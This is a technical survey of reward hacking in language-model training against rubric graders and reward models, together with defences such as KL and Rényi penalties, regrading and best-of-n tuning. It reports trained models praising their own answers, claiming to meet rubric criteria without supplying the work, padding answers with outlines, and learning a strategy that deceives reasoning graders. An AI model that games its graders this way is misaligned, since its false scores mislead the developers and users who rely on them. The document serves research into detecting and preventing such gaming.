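The model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by the end of training. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its scores imply 19%. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

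A model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as listing two items when the rubric asked for three. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The models being trained produced more of the answers that graders already tended to misjudge, and did not need to discover an unusual flaw like the gibberish that fools reward models.

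### A higher rubric score for a worse answer

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained against the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. For each of 500 prompts, they showed the panel of three models one answer from the trained model and one from the base model. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

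The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and met more of the criteria that reward content, but they also made more false claims. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, as the medical rubrics that missed a hundredfold dose also showed.

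The instructions for grading without a rubric probably exaggerated the reversal. Graders had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A different prompt might have given completeness more weight. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight depends on avoiding errors, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the training rubrics. The trained model's overall rating on HealthBench was only 0.24 points below the base model's.

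A stronger training grader reduced this problem too. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. Even in that best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model when the grader had no rubric.

### Planting a known bias

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a bias of their own:

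training grade = clean grade + 0.5 × b

The clean grade comes from an ordinary rubric grader, and b is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Qwen3-4B was trained with each feature on two sets of questions, one on following instructions and one from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the training grade kept rising while the clean grade stalled or fell. The exceptions were the blessing in the instruction-following set and the fixed format in HealthBench, possibly because the model produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them much.

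They dated the onset of each failure to the step at which the gap between the training grade and the clean grade and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. The last column gives IFBench scores, which measure instruction following, for the first set of questions and HealthBench scores for the second.

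| Training questions | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
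| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each set, the more common a feature was in bad answers, the longer the model took to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads at first because training reinforces those answers anyway. There were only six runs, but the order in which the model exploited the features stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage in both sets, leaving the model well below the scores of 31.7 and 42.8 it had before training. A developer who found no problems at step 400 could still have seen them appear later.

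Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a model. The model that learned to praise itself on instruction-following questions scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. On IFBench, it scored almost ten points lower than that model. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader gave higher scores for the habits the model had picked up.

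They also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of a failure. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and training grades, but not the clean grades. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the change is and then narrows down when it began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that checked one step at a time didn't detect three of the six failures. All six runs contained a failure, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

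A bonus of 0.5 is large when a clean grade above 0.5 counts as success. The experiment shows how a model learns to exploit a bias that training rewards, but a real grader's biases may be much weaker and take longer to have a noticeable effect.

### Grading the same answers again

A second grading after training can also reveal errors. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In the first, the small model imitated complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. In the second, on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then trained against the same grader, Qwen3-32B.

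After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the version that had started by imitating answers scored 0.830, but many of its answers described their own merits instead of answering the question. When one prompt asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in physics, the model wrote that its answer contained the full derivation and met the rubric. It received full marks without supplying the derivation. The version prepared by distillation wrote out formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

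A keyword search flagged 3,082 of the first version's 4,096 answers for claims of correctness. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The mean score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit where the quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for an answer, lowered the mean to 0.404.

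| Preparation | Original score | Score after regrading | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 | 75.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 | 1.7% |

The two versions differed by 6.4 points in the original scores and by 48.5 points after regrading. Grading error had hidden a large difference between the two models, whereas the usual concern is that it creates one.

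Scores were also inflated in a run where Wang, Shi and colleagues told the larger model simply to write a complete answer, rather than to maximise its score. The small model learned to produce outlines, with bullet points about what an answer should discuss, and the grader gave credit for the missing content. Regrading lowered the run's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The regraded scores may also be wrong. A grader that must quote evidence for every criterion may reject some good answers, and too few answers from the distillation run were regraded to measure how often this happens. The study's main comparison suggests a smaller error. In that comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to held-out questions under similar instructions, and models that had started by imitating answers scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on their size. Those scores may come from different checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini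 also wrongly passed almost 20% of science criteria in the Scale AI experiment.

### Optimising prompts

Developers often improve a system by rewriting its prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Wahi compares this with training and best-of-n selection and argues that all three can exploit the same grading errors. Prompts have the advantage of being readable, but a small change in wording can have a large effect on the model's behavior.

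*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that rewrote the prompt of a system for finding defects in contracts. The optimiser exploited the grader's sensitivity to keywords, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

The same work describes how optimising the grader's own prompt went wrong. The grader rated the quality of software code from 1 to 5. Tuning its prompt on 15 code directories brought its exact agreement with human scores to 80% (12 of 15). On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, the same prompt agreed with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time (28 of 54). If the first 12 matches held, the grader matched only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%.

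The small sample may also have widened the gap, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The scores for the other 39 directories came from a model that the developers had tuned to match the human scores, so some of the disagreements may be that model's mistakes. Even so, a developer who published the 80% figure would have greatly overstated how well the grader worked.

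After four rounds of rewriting the grading instructions, agreement on the full set had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% only when the developers made the grader give its reasons before its score. In an early version of the system, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a default score of 3. The measured error then fell slightly, because 3 was closer to the human average than the original scores were.

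Testing on held-out questions is the standard protection against this kind of overfitting. In the largest suite, with 100 cases, optimising the prompt raised the score by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the held-out ones. This is good evidence that the gain did not come merely from fitting the prompt to its examples. It is much weaker evidence about grading error, because the same grader scored both groups, and a prompt full of keywords that the grader rewards would do equally well on held-out cases.

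### What happens to the error rates

A grader's leniency cancels out of a reported gain only if it is the same for both models being compared. A model trained against a grader can learn to produce more of the answers that the grader overrates, which increases the reported gain.

The regrading study shows that an old estimate of the error rates can be badly wrong. If the regraded scores are treated as true quality, Qwen3-32B gave credit for about 5% by weight of the criteria that the distilled model's answers failed to meet, but about 71% of those that the other model's answers failed to meet. The grader, questions and rubrics were the same. If an evaluator measured the error rates on the distilled model and used them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the other model's score, the score would change from 0.830 to about 0.82, while the regraded score is 0.404. The calibration set therefore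 has to consist of answers from the model as it is after training.

Fresh calibration matters most when the developer trained or tuned the model with the benchmark's own grader or a similar one. Even then, the grader's errors don't always grow. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, its scores and the panel's rose together. *QUBRIC* (2026) varied the training grader while keeping the questions, rubrics and starting model the same. Training with a 32-billion-parameter grader, a 235-billion-parameter grader or a leading proprietary model produced models of similar quality, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the smallest of these graders may be reliable enough to avoid the failures seen with GPT-4o-mini.

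### When the better grader is also a model

A weakness of all these experiments is that the grader representing true quality is itself a language model or a reward model. If it makes the same mistakes as the training grader, a model can exploit both, and the experiment will record a false gain as real. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that errors may be correlated between reward models and that even correct labels may not capture what people want.

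Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and on fails, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. GPT-OSS-120B thus graded about as well as the panel's members, so the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may include many errors by the panel. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it agreed less with both the experts and the panel. However, the experts had graded answers from older models, and the researchers did not have people grade the answers that training produced.

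A model can also learn to fool the reference grader without training against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 graders to imitate it. When a model was trained against graders that scored answers directly, the result resembled that of Gao and colleagues, with the training grade rising and the reference grade eventually falling. When the graders reasoned before scoring, both grades rose to high levels, but the researchers read the answers and found that the model had learned a strategy for deceiving graders. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for Arena-Hard, which helps explain how a small model could rank above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini at creative writing. The two kinds of Qwen3 grader differed much less in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, so an audit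 would not have predicted such different training results.

The choice of reference grader can also change how common a failure appears to be. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that demand a firm conclusion from evidence that can't support one. One model wrote a rubric for each question, and another wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A third graded that answer and an honest one against the rubric. The rubric counted as exploited if a checking model found unsupported claims in the designed answer and that answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Qin and colleagues then kept 45 rubrics fixed, with their answers and scores, and changed only the setup of the checking model. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with one setup, 66.7% with another and 75.6% with a third. The other two setups also flagged all 15 cases flagged by the most lenient one.

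In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human raters compared answers from a trained model and its base model without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 50.7% of the time and the base model 8.7% of the time, and called the rest ties. By majority verdict, four model graders preferred the trained model 63.3% of the time and the base model 13.3% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 71% with the human raters and 75% with the model graders, so the human raters also saw most of the gain that the model graders found. However, the test was small and the raters were not experts, so they could easily have missed false claims like those that the medical model added to its longer answers.

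## Experiments on KL penalties and their alternatives

The models that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini in Scale AI's experiment did so despite a small KL penalty. The same models might have ended up far worse without the penalty, so researchers have to repeat the training run with and without it to measure its effect.

### Training with and without the penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a standard summarisation task in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model against a reward model of the same size, and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. They then repeated both runs with a "pessimistic" reward model, trained to give low grades to answers whose quality the preference data does not support.

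| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The reference model had a win rate of 25.6%, so training with the ordinary reward model raised the win rate by 14.6 points with the penalty and lowered it by 18.4 points without it. With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. The best results from the two reward models were almost equal, so on this task pessimistic training could replace the penalty but did not improve on it. Pessimistic training did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where true quality was defined as a model's sentiment score. The pessimistic reward model without a penalty led to a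 score of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary one with a penalty.

The table also shows that KL divergence alone is a poor measure of quality. A model 114 nats from the reference wrote summaries as good as those of a model 9.2 nats away. A KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

To make a reward model pessimistic, Xu and colleagues start from the ordinary one and repeat two steps. They use the current reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and then adjust it to reduce

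(average grade of the picked answers − average grade of reference answers) + w · (prediction loss on the preference data)

where w is a fixed weight. The first part lowers the grades of the picked answers, and the second part stops the reward model from lowering grades that the preference data supports. The method can correct only errors that best-of-64 selection finds. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that some reward model of the chosen type matches true quality exactly. And because a language model judged the summaries, any errors it shared with the reward models would count as quality.

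### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty, β. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems until its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition questions peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint with different values of β. Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. Values of 0.001 (which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1), 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving.

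These runs rewarded correct final answers, so grading error was not the cause. The model had learned habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. The researchers measured divergence from the best checkpoint rather than the original model; accuracy deteriorated quickly when they tried the original model as the reference. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how the penalty works, but not about how well it protects against a bad grader.

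One weakness the experiment exposed is that the penalty uses D(π‖π₀), which rises sharply when a model produces answers that the reference model rarely gives, but rises little when the model abandons answers that the reference model often gives. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and training reduces the use of one method to once in 10,000 answers. D(π‖π₀) is then 0.69 nats, while the divergence in the other direction, D(π₀‖π), is 3.9 nats. In the experiment, raising β sharply reduced D(π‖π₀) but had much less effect on D(π₀‖π).

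Instead of using a KL penalty, the ARMOR method includes one correct answer from the reference model in each group of sampled answers and modifies the training objective to allow larger updates towards such answers. Compared with the best earlier checkpoint, accuracy on AIME 2025, which the researchers did not use to choose checkpoints, rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. With an imperfect grader, some of the included answers would be wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and the method would preserve them.

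### Rényi divergence

The proof that a KL penalty fails under heavy-tailed error depends on outputs that become vastly more common while remaining rare. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds*, Zhang and colleagues propose to limit Rényi divergence instead. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm, so a very large ratio can dominate the result even if it applies to few outputs.

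The earlier Pareto example shows the difference. In it, raising the probability of exceeding a threshold t to 10/t adds about 20 to the average grade.

| Threshold t | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Rényi divergence, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 10.4 |

As the errors get rarer and larger, the same score inflation requires less KL divergence. The divergence required stays the same at order 2 and rises at order 3.

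Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a cap on Rényi divergence:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max(U(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

The cap determines the threshold t. Answers graded below t are never produced, and the relative frequency of the others grows as a power of their grade above t. At order 2, an answer 100 points above the threshold gains ten times as much as one 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would gain e⁹⁰ times as much, or about 10³⁹. Extremely high grades have less influence than under the KL penalty because frequency grows more slowly with grade. Zhang and colleagues credit this to the truncation at t, but truncation removes only low grades.

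This form applies only while the cap is below ln(1/m), where m is the share of the base model's answers that get the highest possible grade. With a looser cap, the best policy produces only those answers. If 1% of a base model's answers are worthless and only they get full marks, a cap of 4.6 nats at any order allows a model to produce only worthless answers.

### What the Rényi bound guarantees

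The main guarantee assumes that the chance of a grade differing from its average by more than x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some constant K. The parameter θ is 2 for tails like a normal distribution's, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues then prove that

rise in average grade ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the spread of the base model's grades and c depends on α and θ. Under a fixed cap on Rényi divergence, the average grade therefore cannot grow without limit, as it can under a cap on KL divergence.

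The bound is too loose to estimate how much of a gain is real. For θ = ½ and α = 2, the constant c is about 9.1, so the bound allows a rise of 335C even when the model has not changed at all. A standard argument, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives a tighter limit for order 2:

rise in average grade ≤ σ · √(exp(D₂) − 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the base model's grades. This limit is zero when the divergence is zero, and it holds for any distribution with finite variance.

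Power-law tails such as the Pareto example do not satisfy Zhang and colleagues' assumption. For a tail that falls like 1/xᵃ with a above 1, a similar argument using Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit if the order α is greater than a/(a − 1). In the Pareto example a is 2, so α has to be above 2. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how heavy the tail is before choosing α.

These limits also hold only when the divergence is capped. Developers more often subtract β times the divergence from the average grade, and with heavy-tailed grades that objective has no upper limit, whatever the order of the divergence. Suppose Pr(U > x) = exp(−√x). Restricting a model to outputs with U > D² then produces a divergence of D nats at every order and raises the average grade above D². The penalty is only βD, so the objective grows without limit as D increases, however large β is.

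### Tests with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues used the penalty, not the cap, in their experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions and then trained it for up to 1,500 steps against a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the trained model's answers to 128 held-out prompts, and they used these scores as a proxy for true quality. They tried every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10, always with β = 1.

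To thicken the tails, they standardised the training grades and raised their absolute values to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. This preserves the order of the answers but greatly changes the distances between their grades. With a power of 8, a grade of 3 becomes 6,561 and a grade of 0.5 becomes 0.004. If the original grades have normal tails, a power of 8 gives θ = ¼.

With the KL penalty and powers of 6, 8 and 10, the training grade generally kept rising with divergence, while the stronger grader's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger grader's score typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues stress that they imposed the heavy tails deliberately, so the experiment tests what would happen if a grader had such errors and does not test whether graders have them.

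The comparison is also confounded by penalty strength. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same β is a stronger penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse in runs of this length, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

The training algorithm, GRPO, complicates the link with the theory. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, four in this experiment, and in its usual form subtracts the group's average grade and divides by its standard deviation. No answer in a group of four can then score more than about 1.7, however extreme its original grade. The collapse may be due less to the size of the extreme grades than to the power transformation making ordinary answers almost indistinguishable.

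Zhang and colleagues also added heavy-tailed random noise to the grades, and the curves were again steady under Rényi penalties. For this test they show results only for orders 2 to 10, so the results don't include a KL run for comparison.

### A token-level attack

Another experiment needed no artificial tail and used the method that had produced gibberish outscoring GPT-5's answers. Qwen3-1.7B was trained to produce token sequences that directly exploit a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model received Qwen's token IDs without the prompt, although the two models use different vocabularies. As a check, an older OpenAssistant reward model scored the decoded text.

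Under the KL penalty, the target's grade kept rising while the check score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the grade and the check score both tended to rise and then level off. The upper tail of the target's grades was also thinner under the Rényi penalties, especially at order 4.

This experiment is better evidence than the power transformation that the choice of divergence matters for errors a real reward model makes. But the attack format differs greatly from ordinary training, and the check score came from another reward model that was given the text without its prompt, so a rising check score doesn't establish that the text became useful. The researchers again kept β at 1 for all orders, so the Rényi penalties were stronger as well as different.

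### Why best-of-n limits extreme grades

Best-of-n selection has a built-in limit on probability ratios. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so no answer can become more than n times as common as it was under the base model. Zhang and colleagues extend the earlier formula for its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, to Rényi divergence:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

For the best of 100 answers, the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 3.9, and the Rényi divergence of any order is at most ln 100, or 4.6. Best-of-n therefore cannot combine a tiny KL divergence with a huge Rényi divergence, as a trained model can.

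In the Pareto example, the trained model produced one-in-a-million outputs 1% of the time. Best-of-100 would produce them at most once in 10,000 answers, and it would raise the average grade by about 16 points with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats.

A limit on how far grades can rise does not protect quality, though, because best-of-n still favours any worthless answers that get full marks.

### Chi-squared selection

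Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far best-of-n falls short of some better model π* that a perfect grader would help to imitate. Let ε be the grader's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers and R the range of possible grades. Let C be the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers from π*, which is large if the base model rarely writes answers like those of π*. For a large enough n and up to a constant factor, the shortfall in average quality is at most

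R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + √n · ε

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make misgraded answers up to n times as common. The mean squared grading error of the selected answers can therefore reach nε², and their average grading error can reach √n · ε.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. The theoretical minimum shortfall for any method is proportional to ε. If the grader's error fell to an eighth of its size, the guaranteed shortfall would therefore fall to about a quarter for best-of-n and to an eighth for an ideal method.

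Their alternative achieves the ideal rate by penalising chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² over the base model's outputs. It equals (exp(D₂) − 1)/2, so it rises and falls with the Rényi divergence of order 2. The method works as follows:

1. Sample N answers from the base model and grade them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(U − λ, 0) over the sample equals β.
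3. Return an answer with probability proportional to max(U − λ, 0).

Suppose four answers have grades of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, and the method returns the top answer 87.5% of the time and the second-best 12.5% of the time. With β = 0.25, the threshold is 0.33, and it returns the top three answers 57%, 27% and 17% of the time. Best-of-4 would always return the top answer.

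As N grows with β fixed, the method approaches a fixed distribution instead of continuing to move towards higher grades. It needs roughly R/β samples, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-penalised optimum in a similar way can take exp(R/β) samples, which is about 485 million for grades between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the small model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, relative to the model without selection.

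| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method helped most with the worst grader, where it prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. It had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, which included two other sets of questions, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favoured the method, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192.

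### When best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring error and success differently. They define a grader's error as the share of pairs of base-model answers that it ranks differently from true quality, with a pair tied in only one of the two rankings counting as half an error. They measure success by win rate against the base model instead of average quality. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

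Rankings ignore the size of an error, so a very large grading error counts no more than any other that misranks an answer. The rank-based result is more relevant to benchmarks that report a win rate against a fixed baseline, and the paper extends it to baselines reasonably close to the base model. The 2025 analysis better fits benchmarks that average rubric scores. When answers are either right or wrong, a well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal under both approaches. The chi-squared method uses the numerical grades, and Sriraman and Block show that its shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of a rank-based method.

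Best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large. One solution is to sample N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, so that M sets how strict the selection is and a larger N only makes the cutoff more precise. In the earlier example, where the grader adds 10 points to a random 1% of answers, setting M to 20 would keep average quality near 1.72 standard deviations above the mean however many answers the developer samples, while M = 100 would lose the whole gain. That grader misranks only about 1% of pairs, so a developer would be unlikely to learn from its pairwise accuracy that M = 100 is too strict.

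### Choosing n from true scores

All of these methods have a setting that someone has to choose. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that chooses it from a sample of answers with both grades and true scores. It first converts each grade to a rank u between 0 and 1. If v(u) is the average true quality at rank u, the expected quality of the best of n answers is

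∫ v(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune looks for the n at which this stops rising, where

∫ v(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Expected quality can have both a peak and a trough as n changes, contrary to the paper's theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative v. Suppose answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 are correct, as are those above 0.999, and all others are wrong. Best-of-n accuracy is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. The theorem holds if quality rises and then falls only once as the rank increases. In other cases, an evaluator should calculate expected quality over the whole range of n and not stop at the first solution.

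The algorithm also needs true scores for the answers with the highest grades. Best-of-100 takes 63% of its answers from the top 1% of grades, but a random sample of 200 labelled answers would contain only about two from that range. Labelling more of the highly graded answers, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling, would make better use of the same labelling budget.

In their most realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with another reward model supplying the "true" scores. The graders were small reward models, some trained on data in which 25% of the preferences were deliberately wrong. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as selection increased, and tuning stopped the selection at the peak. When the grader's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, it was best not to select at all.

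They also tuned a softer form of best-of-n, which picks among the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λU). In a synthetic test where the grader ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse, the softer form gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limits on divergence are too conservative because they treat all unusual answers alike, whether or not the grader is likely to misjudge them. They instead subtract a penalty from each answer's grade:

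adjusted grade = U − λ · (prediction error)

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts them well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. The method needs access to the reward model's activations and a set of prompts, but no human labels to train the network.

They tested it on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the OpenAssistant reward model as grader. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

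| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Grade and penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets of questions, however, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the grade worked better than combining the grade with familiarity. The results therefore reflect the weakness of this grader as much as the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, and choosing the weight well requires some true labels.

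### What each method needs

The methods differ in the information they require and in the errors they can limit.

| Method | What it needs | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in training | Base-model probabilities and a choice of β | Moderate errors that the base model rarely makes | Common errors; rare errors of enormous size |
| Rényi or chi-squared limit in training | Base-model probabilities, an order and a cap | Rare errors of enormous size, if the order is high enough | Common errors |
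| Chi-squared or top-share selection | Samples, grades and a choice of β or M | Decline as the number of samples grows | Errors among the grades it still selects |
| HedgeTune | Grades and true scores for the same answers | Selection beyond the best n | A different model or task, where the best n may change |
| Pessimistic reward model | Preference data and further training | High grades that the preference data does not support | Errors that the search during training misses |
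| Unfamiliarity penalty | The reward model's activations and typical answers | High grades for unusual answers | Errors on familiar kinds of answer |

The last column matters most for model-graded benchmarks. In Scale AI's experiment, the trained models gained false credit mainly from ordinary grader leniency, such as full marks for meeting only part of a criterion. Because such answers are neither rare nor unfamiliar, and their grades are not extreme, a Rényi limit or an unfamiliarity penalty would do little to discourage them. A KL penalty would discourage them only by slowing all learning.

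The experiments above did not test this case directly, because they used reward models or answer keys as graders, not language models applying a rubric. For common errors, the most direct remedies are to use a better grader, which reduced false credit in Scale AI's comparison, and to have people label the trained model's answers, which shows when to stop training.

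## Reporting a score together with distance from the base model

Developers can measure a model's KL divergence from its base model even if they trained it without a KL penalty. If they published this with the benchmark score, readers could see how far the model had moved from the base model to get its gain. Papers on training methods often plot the score against KL or compare methods at the same KL. A developer could also publish a penalised score, the score minus β times the KL. That expression is a standard training objective, but a brief search found no benchmark that reports it.

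### Scores plotted against KL

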